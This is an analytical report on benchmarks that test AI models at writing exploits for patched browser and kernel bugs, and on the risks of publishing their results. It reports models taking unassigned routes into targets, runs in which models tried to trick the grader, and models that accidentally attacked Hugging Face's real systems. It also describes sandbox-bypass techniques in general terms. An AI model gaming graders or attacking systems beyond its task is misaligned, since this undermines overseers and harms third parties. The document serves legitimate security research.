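- Tier 2 has five. Two are reading and writing memory outside the sandbox, and the other three reveal where the system has loaded the program, its standard library and its working memory.
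- Tier 1 has two, which are redirecting the program to a place that the grader picks at random and running the attacker's own code. To prove the latter, the exploit has to make a change to the running process that JavaScript has no means of making.

Lee and Brumley call the tier 3 primitives "target-specific" and the tier 2 primitives "general-purpose". "Target" here means V8, not the individual bug. The table shows on how many of the 41 bugs three models reached each tier in the main setting. The second column is an inference from the design, since Lee and Brumley don't test whether parts of one exploit work in another.

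| Tier | What it mostly depends on | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: run the faulty code | The bug | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 4: trigger the bug | The bug | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| 3: primitives inside the sandbox | The bug at first, then V8 | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| 2: primitives beyond the sandbox | V8 and its defences | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 1: control of the program | V8, the processor and the operating system | 18 | 1 | 0 |

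Tier 3 involves both bug-specific and reusable work. Each bug needs its own route to the primitives, but the primitives are the same for every bug, and the later steps don't depend on how the attacker obtained them.

The results fit this division. The public models' progress depended heavily on the type of bug. They often built primitives from bugs in which V8 confuses one type of WebAssembly data with another (WebAssembly is a way to run compiled code in a browser), but not from bugs in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. The 18 bugs that Mythos Preview used to run its own code were more varied. Six were WebAssembly bugs of that type, three came from the compiler and related parts, and nine belonged to an older group. Lee and Brumley conclude that the type of bug matters much less once a model can reliably build general primitives. This makes sense if the later stages are largely the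 same from bug to bug, although 18 successes by one model are a small sample.

The later stages also take most of the effort. In Mythos Preview's successful runs, the last two steps took most of the time. Brumley, writing for his employer, the security company Bugcrowd, says that a person typically needs years of specialised training to get from a crash to full control. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of a known V8 bug. If the part of an exploit that takes the most work is also reusable, an attacker who obtains it saves work on every later bug.

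### Why some reports give 21 instead of 18

Cheng and colleagues write that Mythos Preview ran its own code on 21 of the 41 bugs, counting a bug if the model succeeded in either of two settings. In one setting, the harness reminds the model to submit something if it hasn't done so for a long time, to wrap up when it has used three-quarters of its turns, and to carry on if it stops early. Mythos Preview succeeded on 16 bugs with these reminders and 18 without them.

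If both documents use the same runs, the model succeeded in both settings on

18 + 16 − 21 = 13 bugs,

on five only without reminders and on three only with them. The combined figure gives the model six tries at each bug instead of three, so it is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve. The 18 is better for comparing models under the same conditions. (By coincidence, 21 is also the number of bugs on which Mythos Preview got beyond the sandbox in the main setting.)

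Press coverage has confused the two figures. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* attributes the 21 to runs with occasional human hints, but the reminders are automatic, and the runs that had them produced only 16. Bugcrowd's post says that GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox for around half of the bugs. In the paper, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox on about half of the bugs when it had reminders or OpenAI's coding tool, and it got beyond the sandbox on only one or two, depending on the setting. This matters because the work inside the sandbox is specific to each bug, so a model that stops there lacks the part that would help with the next one.

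### The plan that experts had dismissed

The best example of an n-day test producing an unpublished method involves CVE-2023-6702, one of the V8 bugs in ExploitBench. Existing public exploits for the bug worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that succeeded almost every time in the test. Lee had privately discussed the approach it used with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and the two had quickly dismissed it as too complex. Lee, quoted by Cheng and colleagues, says the model carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly" without any public information on the technique.

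Reliability is valuable to attackers because they may get only one attempt before the program crashes or someone notices. A more reliable exploit can therefore help them even when the bug already has public exploits. The improvement also came from working out how to turn a known mistake into dependable control, and fixing the bug doesn't undo that work.

It isn't clear whether the method would work with other bugs. Neither Lee nor Cheng and colleagues claim that it would, and some of it may depend on details of this one. Two experts had thought of the idea before the model did, but they lacked a practical way to carry it out. Carlini and colleagues argue that some defences work by making exploitation tedious, and that these may become considerably weaker because models can get through tedious steps quickly. For the same reason, a plan that people reject as too laborious may be practical for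 a model. Knowing that such a plan works could by itself help an attacker, who would then know it was worth paying for a model to try it.

The results for two other bugs in ExploitBench were new in a different way. Bugcrowd's post credits Mythos Preview with the first exploit for CVE-2024-7965 on the type of processor in most PCs. CVE-2024-0519 had no public exploit, and The Decoder reports, citing Lee, that human researchers had tried and failed for over a year to reproduce the bug. Both results would help someone attack an unpatched browser. But if the new part is how to reach and trigger the bug, it stops being useful as people install the fix, so the usual argument about the age of the fix applies.

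### Known ways past the defences

In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with several standard defences switched off, then switched them on and had each model retry the tasks it had solved. Across all seven models, the retries succeeded in 69 of 369 cases (19%): 37 of 246 on ordinary programs, 20 of 87 on V8 and 12 of 36 on the Linux kernel. Each retry was a single attempt, so chance accounts for some of the failures.

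The surviving exploits got past the defences in ways that appear across unrelated bugs:

- In ordinary programs, some exploits coped with randomised memory addresses by changing only part of an address or guessing the few bits they didn't know. They never had to learn the whole address.
- In V8, exploits used two known ways out of the sandbox. One involves the part of V8 that handles WebAssembly and the other the part that handles regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Both turn control of memory inside the sandbox into influence outside it.
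- In the Linux kernel, some exploits gained administrator rights by altering settings that the kernel keeps in writable memory. Others worked out where the kernel had loaded from indirect signs, known as a side channel.

These methods can stay useful for years. Wang and colleagues trace the use of kernel settings to an exploit from December 2016 and the side channel to a flaw catalogued in January 2023. The WebAssembly route comes from a January 2024 analysis of an exploit that attackers had already used. Competitors used the regular-expression route against two successive Chrome versions in Google's V8 exploit contest, and in another hacking competition. The 2016 bug was fixed about ten years ago, but the method its exploit demonstrated still helped models attack other kernel bugs in 2026.

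Carlini and colleagues think defences that only slow attackers down may weaken, but they class address randomisation in the kernel as a "hard barrier" that remains important. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such a barrier is hard only until someone knows a way around it. After that, getting past it in each new exploit takes only the work of applying the bypass.

Once defenders close a bypass, it no longer helps exploit any bug. GPT-5.4, for example, started from a V8 bug that caused a crash only in a version built for developers, and turned it into an exploit that ran its own code on the normal version. The exploit stopped working when Wang and colleagues restored address randomisation and the sandboxes, even though the bug was still there. The model had found a good way to get exploitation primitives from the bug, but it had no way to bypass those defences.

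### How far the reuse goes

In most of the known cases, the models applied textbook methods, so publishing their exploits teaches attackers nothing general. All the V8 and kernel methods just described were public before the tests. Lee and Brumley read the models' transcripts and found that the models drew on patterns learned in training, much as a human researcher would, and didn't reproduce whole exploits from memory. An attacker with a capable model can therefore already use a public method without having read about it.

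The same observation shows that published methods carry over. A model that has learned a technique from write-ups of one bug can apply it to a bug that has no write-up. *RCE in Ladybird* (Dang and Duong, 2026) describes an example in Ladybird, a new web browser that shares no code with other browsers. As far as Dang and Duong knew, nobody had published an exploit for it. Claude found a bug in the code that connects the browser to WebAssembly and wrote a working exploit within a few hours. The standard primitives that researchers had developed for older engines worked almost unchanged, because engines that implement the same language and have to be fast end up with similar designs.

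Dang and Duong later learned that another researcher had reported the bug and published an exploit for it a few days earlier, so the engine was not quite as unexplored as they had thought. This doesn't much weaken the case that techniques can be reused, since both exploits came from people or models applying experience from other browsers. The earlier patch had blocked one way of reaching the bug but missed another, which Claude used.

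Incomplete fixes like this are fairly common. According to Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days*, 17 of the 41 zero-days that attackers were caught using in 2022 were variants of previously reported vulnerabilities. Even the trigger, the part of an exploit that a fix should make useless, can sometimes lead an attacker to a similar bug that is still exploitable.

Exploitation techniques carry over only up to a point. Dang and Duong think that three layers of defence in Safari would each have stopped the Ladybird exploit, and that Chrome has equivalents. The techniques for the early stages carried over from other browsers, but the exploit succeeded because Ladybird lacked the defences that make the later stages hard elsewhere.

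Exploits also depend on the exact version of the software. Wang and colleagues point out that changing the version or settings can alter the kernel so much that an attacker needs a different strategy for each build. ExploitBench avoids this problem by using one fixed build of V8 for each bug. Lee and Brumley say they don't test whether an exploit works when the version is uncertain or memory is in a different state, or whether it could become a usable attack. The 18 successes therefore don't measure how often Mythos Preview could break into real browsers, and the near-perfect reliability of the CVE-2023-6702 exploit applies only to the test set-up.

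Because of this dependence, finished exploit code carries over less well than the ideas behind it. An attacker can't expect the last stages of one exploit to run when pasted into another, but knowing which technique defeats which defence removes much of the uncertainty. The attacker then has to adapt the details, which is the kind of laborious work that models do well.

A weaker model may not be able to apply a published technique to another bug. Gemini 3.1 Pro built primitives inside the V8 sandbox on 16 of the 41 bugs, more than any other public model in the main setting, but never escaped the sandbox. Ways to escape had been public for at least two years. Google may have closed them in the versions that ExploitBench uses, or the model may not have been able to apply them. If Google had closed them, a newly published escape could turn many of those 16 partial successes into exploits, but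 it would help much less if the model couldn't apply the earlier ones.

### Evidence from real attacks

Real attackers rely heavily on known methods. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (2022) examined 58 zero-days that attackers had used and found that only two stood out as new. One had an unusually sophisticated exploit, and the other escaped a sandbox through errors in the program's logic. The rest resembled publicly known vulnerabilities, and attackers were still succeeding with techniques from earlier years. Project Zero argues that zero-days will become harder to exploit once public methods stop working.

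This finding supports both sides. It shows that a technique can be useful against bugs that nobody knew about when the technique became public, so fixing the original bug doesn't end the danger. But it also suggests that attackers already have enough working techniques and one more description of a familiar method would make little difference to them.

New methods are more valuable. Coruna, a set of tools for breaking into iPhones, contains 23 exploits in five complete attacks, according to The Hacker News (2026). Google found that shared software connects the pieces, and that the most advanced exploits use techniques and bypasses that weren't public. *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* reports that every one of the flaws had a fix by the time Google saw Coruna using it. Some had earlier been zero-days in unrelated campaigns. Attackers therefore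 kept using unpublished techniques after Apple had fixed the bugs, though only against phones without the updates. Coruna shows that skilled attackers have unpublished methods that other attackers would have reason to want, but it doesn't show those methods working on new bugs.

The most direct evidence of danger would be a technique that researchers first demonstrated on a fixed bug and attackers later used on a different one. None of the cases here clearly fits. The WebAssembly route out of the V8 sandbox passed from attackers to researchers and then to models. The 2016 kernel method spread from a published exploit to later tests, which is evidence of reuse but not of an attack. Even if attackers had learned a technique from researchers' work on a fixed bug, it would be hard to prove, because an exploit rarely contains evidence of where its author learned a method, and two people can invent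 the same one independently.

The closest parallel is return-oriented programming, in which an attacker assembles a program from fragments of code that the target already contains. Hovav Shacham described it in a 2007 paper, and it became a standard part of real exploits. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview used it in 2026 to take over the FreeBSD operating system through a bug that had gone unnoticed for 17 years. This history shows that a general technique can remain useful 19 years after it is published, although Shacham's method didn't come from testing an old bug.

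Publication also helps defenders. Stack canaries are secret values that reveal when an attacker has overwritten part of a program's memory. They were introduced in 1998, two years after a famous hacker magazine article explained how to carry out such attacks. Dang and Duong write that the defences in today's browsers took eighteen years to build, and that each layer was added because of earlier exploits of the kind Claude wrote for Ladybird. A defence against a technique protects people from bugs that nobody has found yet, which a patch for one bug can't do.

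Known techniques are also easier to detect. *V8 Heap Archaeology* (Liam D., 2026) explains that the primitives attackers build in V8 leave recognisable traces in Chrome's memory. Defenders can look for those traces without knowing which bug the attacker used, but they need to know how attackers build the primitives.

But defenders often respond slowly or incompletely. In the FreeBSD case, canaries had existed for 28 years, yet the compiler had left one out for the piece of memory that Mythos Preview overwrote. FreeBSD also doesn't randomise the address at which its kernel loads. Publishing a technique gives defenders a reason to act, but attackers can use it in the meantime.

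### When a technique needs its own decision

A technique deserves its own disclosure decision if it works without the bug it came from, still works on current versions of the software, and isn't already public in enough detail to use. Otherwise, the tester can make one disclosure decision for the whole exploit, based mainly on how many machines still lack the fix.

Testers can check the first two conditions directly. They can add a flaw that provides the same starting primitive to the current version of the program, then see whether the later stages of the exploit still work. If they do, the fix for the original bug doesn't protect against those stages. For V8, the most important thing to look for is a new way out of the sandbox, because it could be combined with any bug that gives control inside the sandbox. Mythos Preview gained control of the program on 18 of the 21 bugs where it had escaped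 the sandbox, so a capable attacker faces few obstacles after that point.

Whether a technique is new is harder to judge. Lee recognised the CVE-2023-6702 plan as unpublished because he had considered it himself. A less experienced tester might have seen only another successful exploit for an old bug. Carlini and colleagues were unsure they had explained their two Linux exploits correctly. Models are writing exploits that their testers can't easily follow, so an expert on the target needs to read them before publication.

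The Linux walkthroughs also show why the age of a fix isn't enough to establish that publishing an exploit is safe. Carlini and colleagues used them as stand-ins for exploits that they had to keep secret. They add that the model's exploits for most other major operating systems, also still secret, used essentially the same techniques as its earlier ones. The bugs in the walkthroughs had been patched for over a year, which is a reason to think that those bugs are less dangerous, but it isn't evidence about any method that the walkthroughs share with the secret exploits. If those methods were already well known, publishing them did little harm, but that is a separate argument, which Carlini and colleagues don't make.

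In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues promise to withhold any previously unknown vulnerabilities or exploitation techniques their tests reveal until a patch is available or the standard 90 days have passed. This rule works well for a flaw in a sandbox, which the maintainers can fix like any other bug. It works less well for a method that relies on how the software normally behaves, such as the use of kernel settings from 2016. Blocking such a method may require a redesign that takes years, so after 90 days attackers could still use it against fully updated machines.

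## Do the tests turn up new vulnerabilities or help train attackers?

Tests on fixed bugs can turn up new vulnerabilities, because models often break in through a flaw other than the one assigned. In most cases it isn't known whether that other flaw is still unfixed. The tests also produce material that can be used to train models to attack. Automatic graders are probably the most useful part of that material. The measured gains from training models to imitate old exploits are small and uneven.

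### How ExploitGym tells which bug a model used

Wang and colleagues released ExploitGym in May 2026. Of its 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 involve V8 and 193 involve the Linux kernel. For each task, the model gets the source code of the vulnerable version, a short description of the bug and an input that triggers it. By default, it doesn't get the patch. It has two hours to turn the input into an exploit that captures the flag, a random secret it can't read with its starting permissions.

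Capturing the flag proves that the model broke in, but not which bug it used. So a second AI agent, called the judge, reads the record of the run and the finished exploit. The attempt counts as a success only if the judge decides that the model used the assigned bug and didn't take a shortcut, such as copying a known public exploit.

| Model | Captured the flag | Used the assigned bug | Got in another way |
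|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

Across all seven models, 206 of the 575 break-ins (36%) didn't count as successes because the model got in another way.

The figure of 69 for Mythos Preview may be slightly too low. Wang and colleagues used two judges, one running on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.6, and compared both with human experts on 58 runs. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the experts every time. The Claude judge made two mistakes, both times deciding that a model had used the assigned bug when it had used another. Only the Claude judge scored the Mythos Preview runs. It missed two of the 28 unrelated exploits in the comparison, so if it missed the same share for Mythos Preview, the true number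 would be about

69 × 28/26 ≈ 74.

Wang and colleagues also read runs by hand and found two patterns. Usually, while studying the assigned bug, the model found a more useful flaw nearby, such as code that checked its input less carefully, and switched to that. More rarely, the model abandoned the assigned bug as unexploitable and searched for an entirely different way in, by reading the source code or, in a few cases, by fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs until one makes it misbehave). Opus 4.7 often gave up early when a bug looked unpromising, which helps explain why it solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6.

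### Whether the other flaws are new

The models may have found fewer than 206 new vulnerabilities. All seven worked on the same tasks, so several may have used the same flaw. Each task also uses an old version of the software, and its maintainers may have since learned of the other flaws and fixed them. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may already know about vulnerabilities in older versions. They don't report how many of the other flaws are still unfixed.

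To find out whether a test has turned up a new vulnerability, someone has to check each flaw against the current version of the software. The tester can start by running the old exploit on that version. If it works, the flaw is still there. If it fails, the flaw may still be there, because a harmless change to the program can move data in memory and break the exploit. The tester then has to find the faulty code and see whether anyone has fixed it. If the flaw is still open and the maintainers don't know about it, the test has found a zero-day.

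Some test designs give early warning of unfixed flaws. In Anthropic's Firefox test, an exploit that works on both the old build and the repaired one must be using something other than the assigned bug. The grader marks such an exploit wrong, so a tester who looks only at the scores could miss the warning.

Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports three confirmed zero-days that the company, which tests models for AI developers, found by accident. They turned up after it expanded its tests to cover software more like what people run in practice. Two were in Soft Serve, a program for hosting code, and one was in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. Irregular reported all three, and the maintainers fixed them.

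A test on an old version is less likely to turn up a zero-day by accident, because other people have had time to find and fix the same flaws. But if the assigned bug was fixed last month, the target is only about a month out of date, and most of its undiscovered flaws are probably in the current version too. A recent n-day is therefore riskier to test than an old one, both because fewer machines have the fix and because any other flaw the model finds is more likely to still be in the current version.

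Lee and Brumley confirmed "to the best of our ability" that the models in ExploitBench had produced no zero-days. Their test covered only 41 bugs in one heavily examined program, so the result is weak evidence about whether models would produce any in the less carefully studied projects in ExploitGym.

The models can also find previously unknown vulnerabilities in software that isn't part of the test. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that models working on ExploitGym used at least three of them in the July incident. OpenAI reported the one in its package server to the software's maker, along with others its models found in the same product during the review.

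Some testers now look for zero-days deliberately. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark uses real software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model found several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices, and that the older GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model found and exploited several more. A model with this ability is also more likely to find a new vulnerability by accident when a tester assigns it an old one.

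### When a fix points to similar bugs

A patch can lead attackers to unfixed bugs. Programmers often repeat a mistake or copy faulty code, and the person who fixes one instance may not look for the others. A patch may also be incomplete, as the first one for the Ladybird bug was.

The best figure on how often attackers exploit variants of known bugs comes from Google, which counted 17 among the 41 zero-days of 2022 (41%). That is a share of zero-days, whereas a tester needs to know what share of fixed bugs have a related bug still open. Researchers report tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a year, so 17 variants is a tiny share of all fixes. The risk is probably higher for the bugs that testers choose, since browsers and operating systems are common targets for zero-day attacks. Google's count also includes only the attacks that somebody caught.

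ExploitGym suggests that models are good at finding related flaws. In the more common of the two patterns, the model found the other flaw close to the assigned bug without the patch. The trigger and a short description were enough to lead it to the right part of the code. But the main test ran with standard defences off, so many of these nearby flaws may be hard to exploit in normal use.

A write-up that explains why the code was wrong can be risky to publish even after every machine has the fix, because readers can learn from it what kind of mistake to look for. Maintainers can use the same explanation to search for related bugs, and they have an advantage if they get it before the public does.

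### How a grader can train a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. The developer needs a supply of tasks, an environment to attempt them in, and a grader that can score thousands of attempts without human help. An n-day benchmark can provide all three.

A grader that scores each step is especially useful for training weak models, which may never complete an exploit. In ExploitBench's main setting, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 of the 41 bugs but never built a primitive. If the grader gave credit only for running the attacker's own code, Kimi K2.6 would score zero every time and training would have nothing to reinforce. Because ExploitBench scores up to 16 capabilities separately, training could reinforce the attempts that got furthest.

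Lee and Brumley argue that graders for reinforcement learning should be consistent, because random errors in the scores make it harder for the model to learn what worked. Their grader always gives the same result for the same submission and random settings, which an AI judge can't guarantee. They also advise against training with mid-run reminders, since the model may learn to depend on them. They say developers can use the same environment for training and testing. But a developer who trains on the test's own bugs can no longer treat a high score as evidence of general ability.

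Good graders are hard to build, so a public one can save a developer a lot of work. In ExploitBench, 429 submissions relied on a fixed memory address that the model had guessed or seen in an earlier attempt, and they earned no credit for it. A less strict grader would have rewarded them, and training on those rewards would have taught the model a trick that fails on other machines.

ExploitGym's scoring is less detailed, but it could suit an attacker just as well. Researchers use the judge because they want to know whether a model can exploit one particular bug. Someone training a model to break into computers wouldn't care which bug it used, and could reward it just for capturing the flag. ExploitGym also has many more tasks than ExploitBench, whose 41 bugs in a single program may teach a model little about other software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has even more, with 1,507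 known vulnerabilities from 188 projects, but it mainly rewards triggering a bug rather than taking control.

Training seems to improve exploit writing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for exploit development and other security research. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Cyber on ExploitGym. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3. These examples show that developers have a use for such training material, though not that a public benchmark supplied it.

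### What a model can learn by imitation

A developer can also train a model to imitate finished exploits. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, a June study from the network equipment company Cisco. They collected public exploits for more than 4,500 known vulnerabilities, had a stronger model clean them up and add step-by-step reasoning, and trained Qwen3-8B on the result.

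They then asked the model to write exploits for 68 other known vulnerabilities. GPT-5.2 compared each answer with a human-written exploit and gave it up to 26 points. On 46 vulnerabilities that let an attacker run code remotely, the average rose from 6.58 to 9.38, a gain of 43%. On the other 22, which let an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder, it fell from 13.53 to 10.18. Averaged over all 68, the gain was only

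(46 × 2.80 − 22 × 3.35) / 68 ≈ 0.8 points.

Even the 43% gain on remote attacks is less alarming than it sounds. Nearly a third of it (0.87 of 2.80 points) came from a criterion that rewards harmless test code and penalises destructive side effects. The score for aiming at the right flaw in the right way rose only from 0.77 to 1.03 out of 5. Chen and colleagues also didn't run the exploits, so a higher score doesn't mean more of them worked. An attacker would have gained more by downloading a larger model such as Kimi K2.5, which is also open-weight and scored 14.54 on the remote attacks without this training.

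The study may understate what a model could learn from transcripts. Its public exploits show only finished code, and a model added the reasoning afterwards. A transcript shows how a model responded when an attempt failed, which is much of the work of writing an exploit. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-Genie, a system that rebuilds vulnerable software from public information and writes code that demonstrates the bug. It succeeded for 428 of 841 vulnerabilities, at an average cost of $2.77 each. The researchers published its transcripts partly to help others train models that run on their own computers, because open-source models performed poorly at the task. CVE-Genie uses existing OpenAI models, so its success rate doesn't show how much training on the transcripts would help.

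Imitation works best when the examples show the whole task. ExploitBench's public transcripts mostly stop early, because the models they cover rarely got beyond V8's sandbox. Lee and Brumley didn't release the transcripts of Mythos Preview, which are the most worth imitating. That limits what others can learn by imitation, but a model trained through reinforcement learning in the public environments could still discover methods that no transcript contains.

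The public transcripts would also be fairly cheap to replace. The eight models' average costs per run add up to $157.93, and each model made three attempts at each of the 41 bugs in the main setting. Repeating those runs would cost about

$157.93 × 123 ≈ $19,400.

Lee and Brumley used the models' ordinary public access, so other customers could have made similar transcripts at that time. But for ExploitGym's runs, the models' developers had switched off safeguards for approved researchers. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's normal filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88% of tasks, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. Full transcripts of the unfiltered runs would therefore give outsiders examples that they couldn't get from the model.

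### What each project released

The three projects released different combinations of material.

| Project | Code and environments | Records of runs |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Code and reproducible environments for most tasks | A shortened account of one GPT-5.4 run, in the paper |
| ExploitBench | All code and containers, including the grader | Full transcripts for eight public models, none for Mythos Preview |
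| CVE-Genie | Code, finished exploits and the programs that check them | Full logs, mainly from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini |

Wang and colleagues link to ExploitGym's code from the paper's web page. The newsletter kenhuangus reports that the first full version contains 869 of the 898 tasks. The tasks come with inputs that trigger the bugs, and some of these inputs didn't exist before. For bugs that people had found by reading code, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write the input, then checked it by hand. For some kernel bugs, they cut a public exploit down until it only triggered the bug.

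The ExploitBench dataset includes failed runs and runs in which a model tried to trick the grader. Researchers can use these runs to study cheating, but a developer could also use them to teach a model what doesn't work.

CVE-Genie's release reveals the most, because it includes finished exploits. No proof of concept was available beforehand for 231 of the 428 vulnerabilities. Ullah and colleagues consider the release safe because every bug has a public patch. Patches protect updated machines, but they don't make the logs any less useful as training data. Many of the exploits are simple, however. The paper's main example is only a proof of concept that crashes a program by giving it a deeply nested list.

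### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Researchers justify these releases partly by saying they also help defenders. Ullah and colleagues say that tools for finding and fixing bugs need realistic examples for training and testing, and that attackers shouldn't be the only ones with good automation. Lee and Brumley suggest that security teams could run a model on each new bug report and first fix the bugs it gets furthest in exploiting.

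Defenders are already using models with these skills to find new vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes how the security firm asked a model to look for dangerous bugs in zlib, a widely used compression library. In one day, the model built a fuzzing system that would have taken a skilled researcher weeks. It found several flaws, and the firm is withholding the details until the maintainers have fixed them. But the firm also concludes that a lack of expertise no longer stops most attackers from doing the same.

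Another defence is that capable attackers can build their own materials. Much of the raw material is public, including Google's bug trackers and its collection of kernel exploits. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a researcher who built a vulnerability-finding system and used it to discover zero-days with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. The researcher argues that this ability comes from both the models and the software that directs them. If so, skilled attackers don't need a benchmark's code, but less skilled ones could gain a lot from public software of this kind.

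Assembling test material also takes less time than it used to. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 43 people spent 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory bugs in Linux, or almost ten hours per bug. CVE-Genie's successful runs took 18 minutes on average, but it mostly handled easier bugs and reproduced only three of ten in a common class of memory error. Difficult targets still take work. Wang and colleagues started with 403 possible V8 bugs and could build working tasks for only 185. A ready-made set of browser or kernel tasks therefore saves an attacker more effort than a set of simple web bugs.

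Few criminals are likely to train a model themselves, because training takes expertise and expensive hardware. It is more plausible that a developer would train an open-weight model on public hacking tasks, perhaps for legitimate reasons, and that criminals would then download it. One developer could thus help thousands of people who could never have used the benchmark themselves. It would be hard to tell how much the benchmark had contributed, since a developer that has the resources to train such a model could also build its own tasks.

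To train a tool that finds or repairs bugs, defenders mainly need a release to include the vulnerable code, the fix and an input that triggers the bug. They have much less use for a grader that rewards escaping a sandbox or for a transcript of a complete exploit. The main exceptions are teams that rank bugs by how far a model can exploit them and researchers who test whether general defences work, because both need to see the later stages of an attack.

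## Is n-day testing safer than other ways to measure the same ability?

N-day testing is generally safer than hunting for zero-days, because people can protect themselves from an n-day exploit by installing the fix. This advantage shrinks when testers choose recent bugs, which they often do to make sure the model hasn't memorised the answers. N-day testing is riskier than giving a model invented puzzles, which don't produce exploits for real software.

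The table compares the main options. In a private n-day test, the tester keeps the environments, exploits and transcripts.

| Kind of test | Who is exposed if an exploit gets out | Could the model already know the answer? | Can outsiders repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented puzzles | Nobody | Yes, if solutions are online | Yes, if the puzzles are public |
| Public n-day test | Machines without the fix | Often | Yes |
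| Private n-day test | Machines without the fix | Often | No |
| Zero-day hunt | Everyone who runs the software | Seldom | No, though they can check each exploit after the fix |

### Invented puzzles

The usual puzzle is a capture-the-flag challenge on a small program or network built with a planted flaw. An exploit for that flaw normally doesn't work on any other system, so the tester can publish everything. Testers can also write new puzzles for each model, which rules out memorised answers.

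Most puzzles are much smaller and simpler than a browser or a kernel, so a high score is weaker evidence that a model can carry out real attacks. According to Parameter, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on capture-the-flag challenges in November 2025. When Pu and colleagues gave the same model the patches for 100 real kernel bugs, it triggered 56 of the bugs, and the test didn't require it to exploit them. The two scores come from different tasks, but they suggest that puzzles can make a model look more capable of real exploitation than it is. Puzzles can also become too easy. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview mostly saturated their existing benchmarks, scoring too close to the top for them to measure further progress.

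Puzzles are harmless to publish, but running them can still cause harm, as Anthropic's capture-the-flag incidents showed. A model is less likely to mistake a real company for a fictional target in an offline n-day test on a local copy of a browser. Good isolation matters more for safety during a test than whether the bug is real.

Testers can also make an n-day test less hazardous by asking the model for only part of an exploit. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) introduces KEX-bench, which requires a primitive, such as a controlled write to memory, rather than full control of the machine. A beginner who obtained the result would still have to finish the exploit, though an expert might do so quickly. The test also doesn't measure whether the model could have finished the exploit alone.

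### Zero-day hunting

Carlini and colleagues moved from known bugs to zero-days partly because they couldn't always tell whether a model had solved an old bug or remembered the solution. A model can't have memorised a bug that nobody knew about. Looking for zero-days also helps maintainers, who can fix the bugs that testers report.

OpenAI has since done this on a large scale. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a single $1.2 million run that confirmed 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and generated patches for them. Each flaw let an ordinary user gain administrator rights. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that the agents built working exploits for all 948. A thief who took the exploits for unfixed flaws could have attacked even fully updated machines. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack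 Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the run also produced at least ten previously unknown exploitation techniques. Some of those techniques may remain useful after the maintainers fix the bugs.

Finding a bug also doesn't protect anyone until maintainers fix it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fixed almost none of the bugs the model had found. Anthropic pays security professionals to check reports before sending them, so that maintainers aren't overwhelmed. Other people are less careful. Uko (2026), in *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop*, reports that Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source reward programme on 1 October 2026, after maintainers had received thousands of poor reports written with AI. Google won't resume accepting them until 2027.

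Outsiders can't check an exploit that the tester has to keep secret. Carlini and colleagues partly addressed this by publishing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from their secret files. They promised to release each file within 135 days of reporting the vulnerability. Anyone can then compute the file's hash and confirm that it is the file they had in April. Until the release, the hash shows only that they have committed to some file, not that the exploit in it works.

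A zero-day hunt also doesn't give a clear success rate, because nobody knows how many bugs there were to find. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for under $20,000. The run that found the most serious bug cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The next model can't repeat the hunt on equal terms, because the maintainers will have fixed some of the bugs. Cheng and colleagues call such results qualitative and argue that precise measurement needs benchmarks of known bugs.

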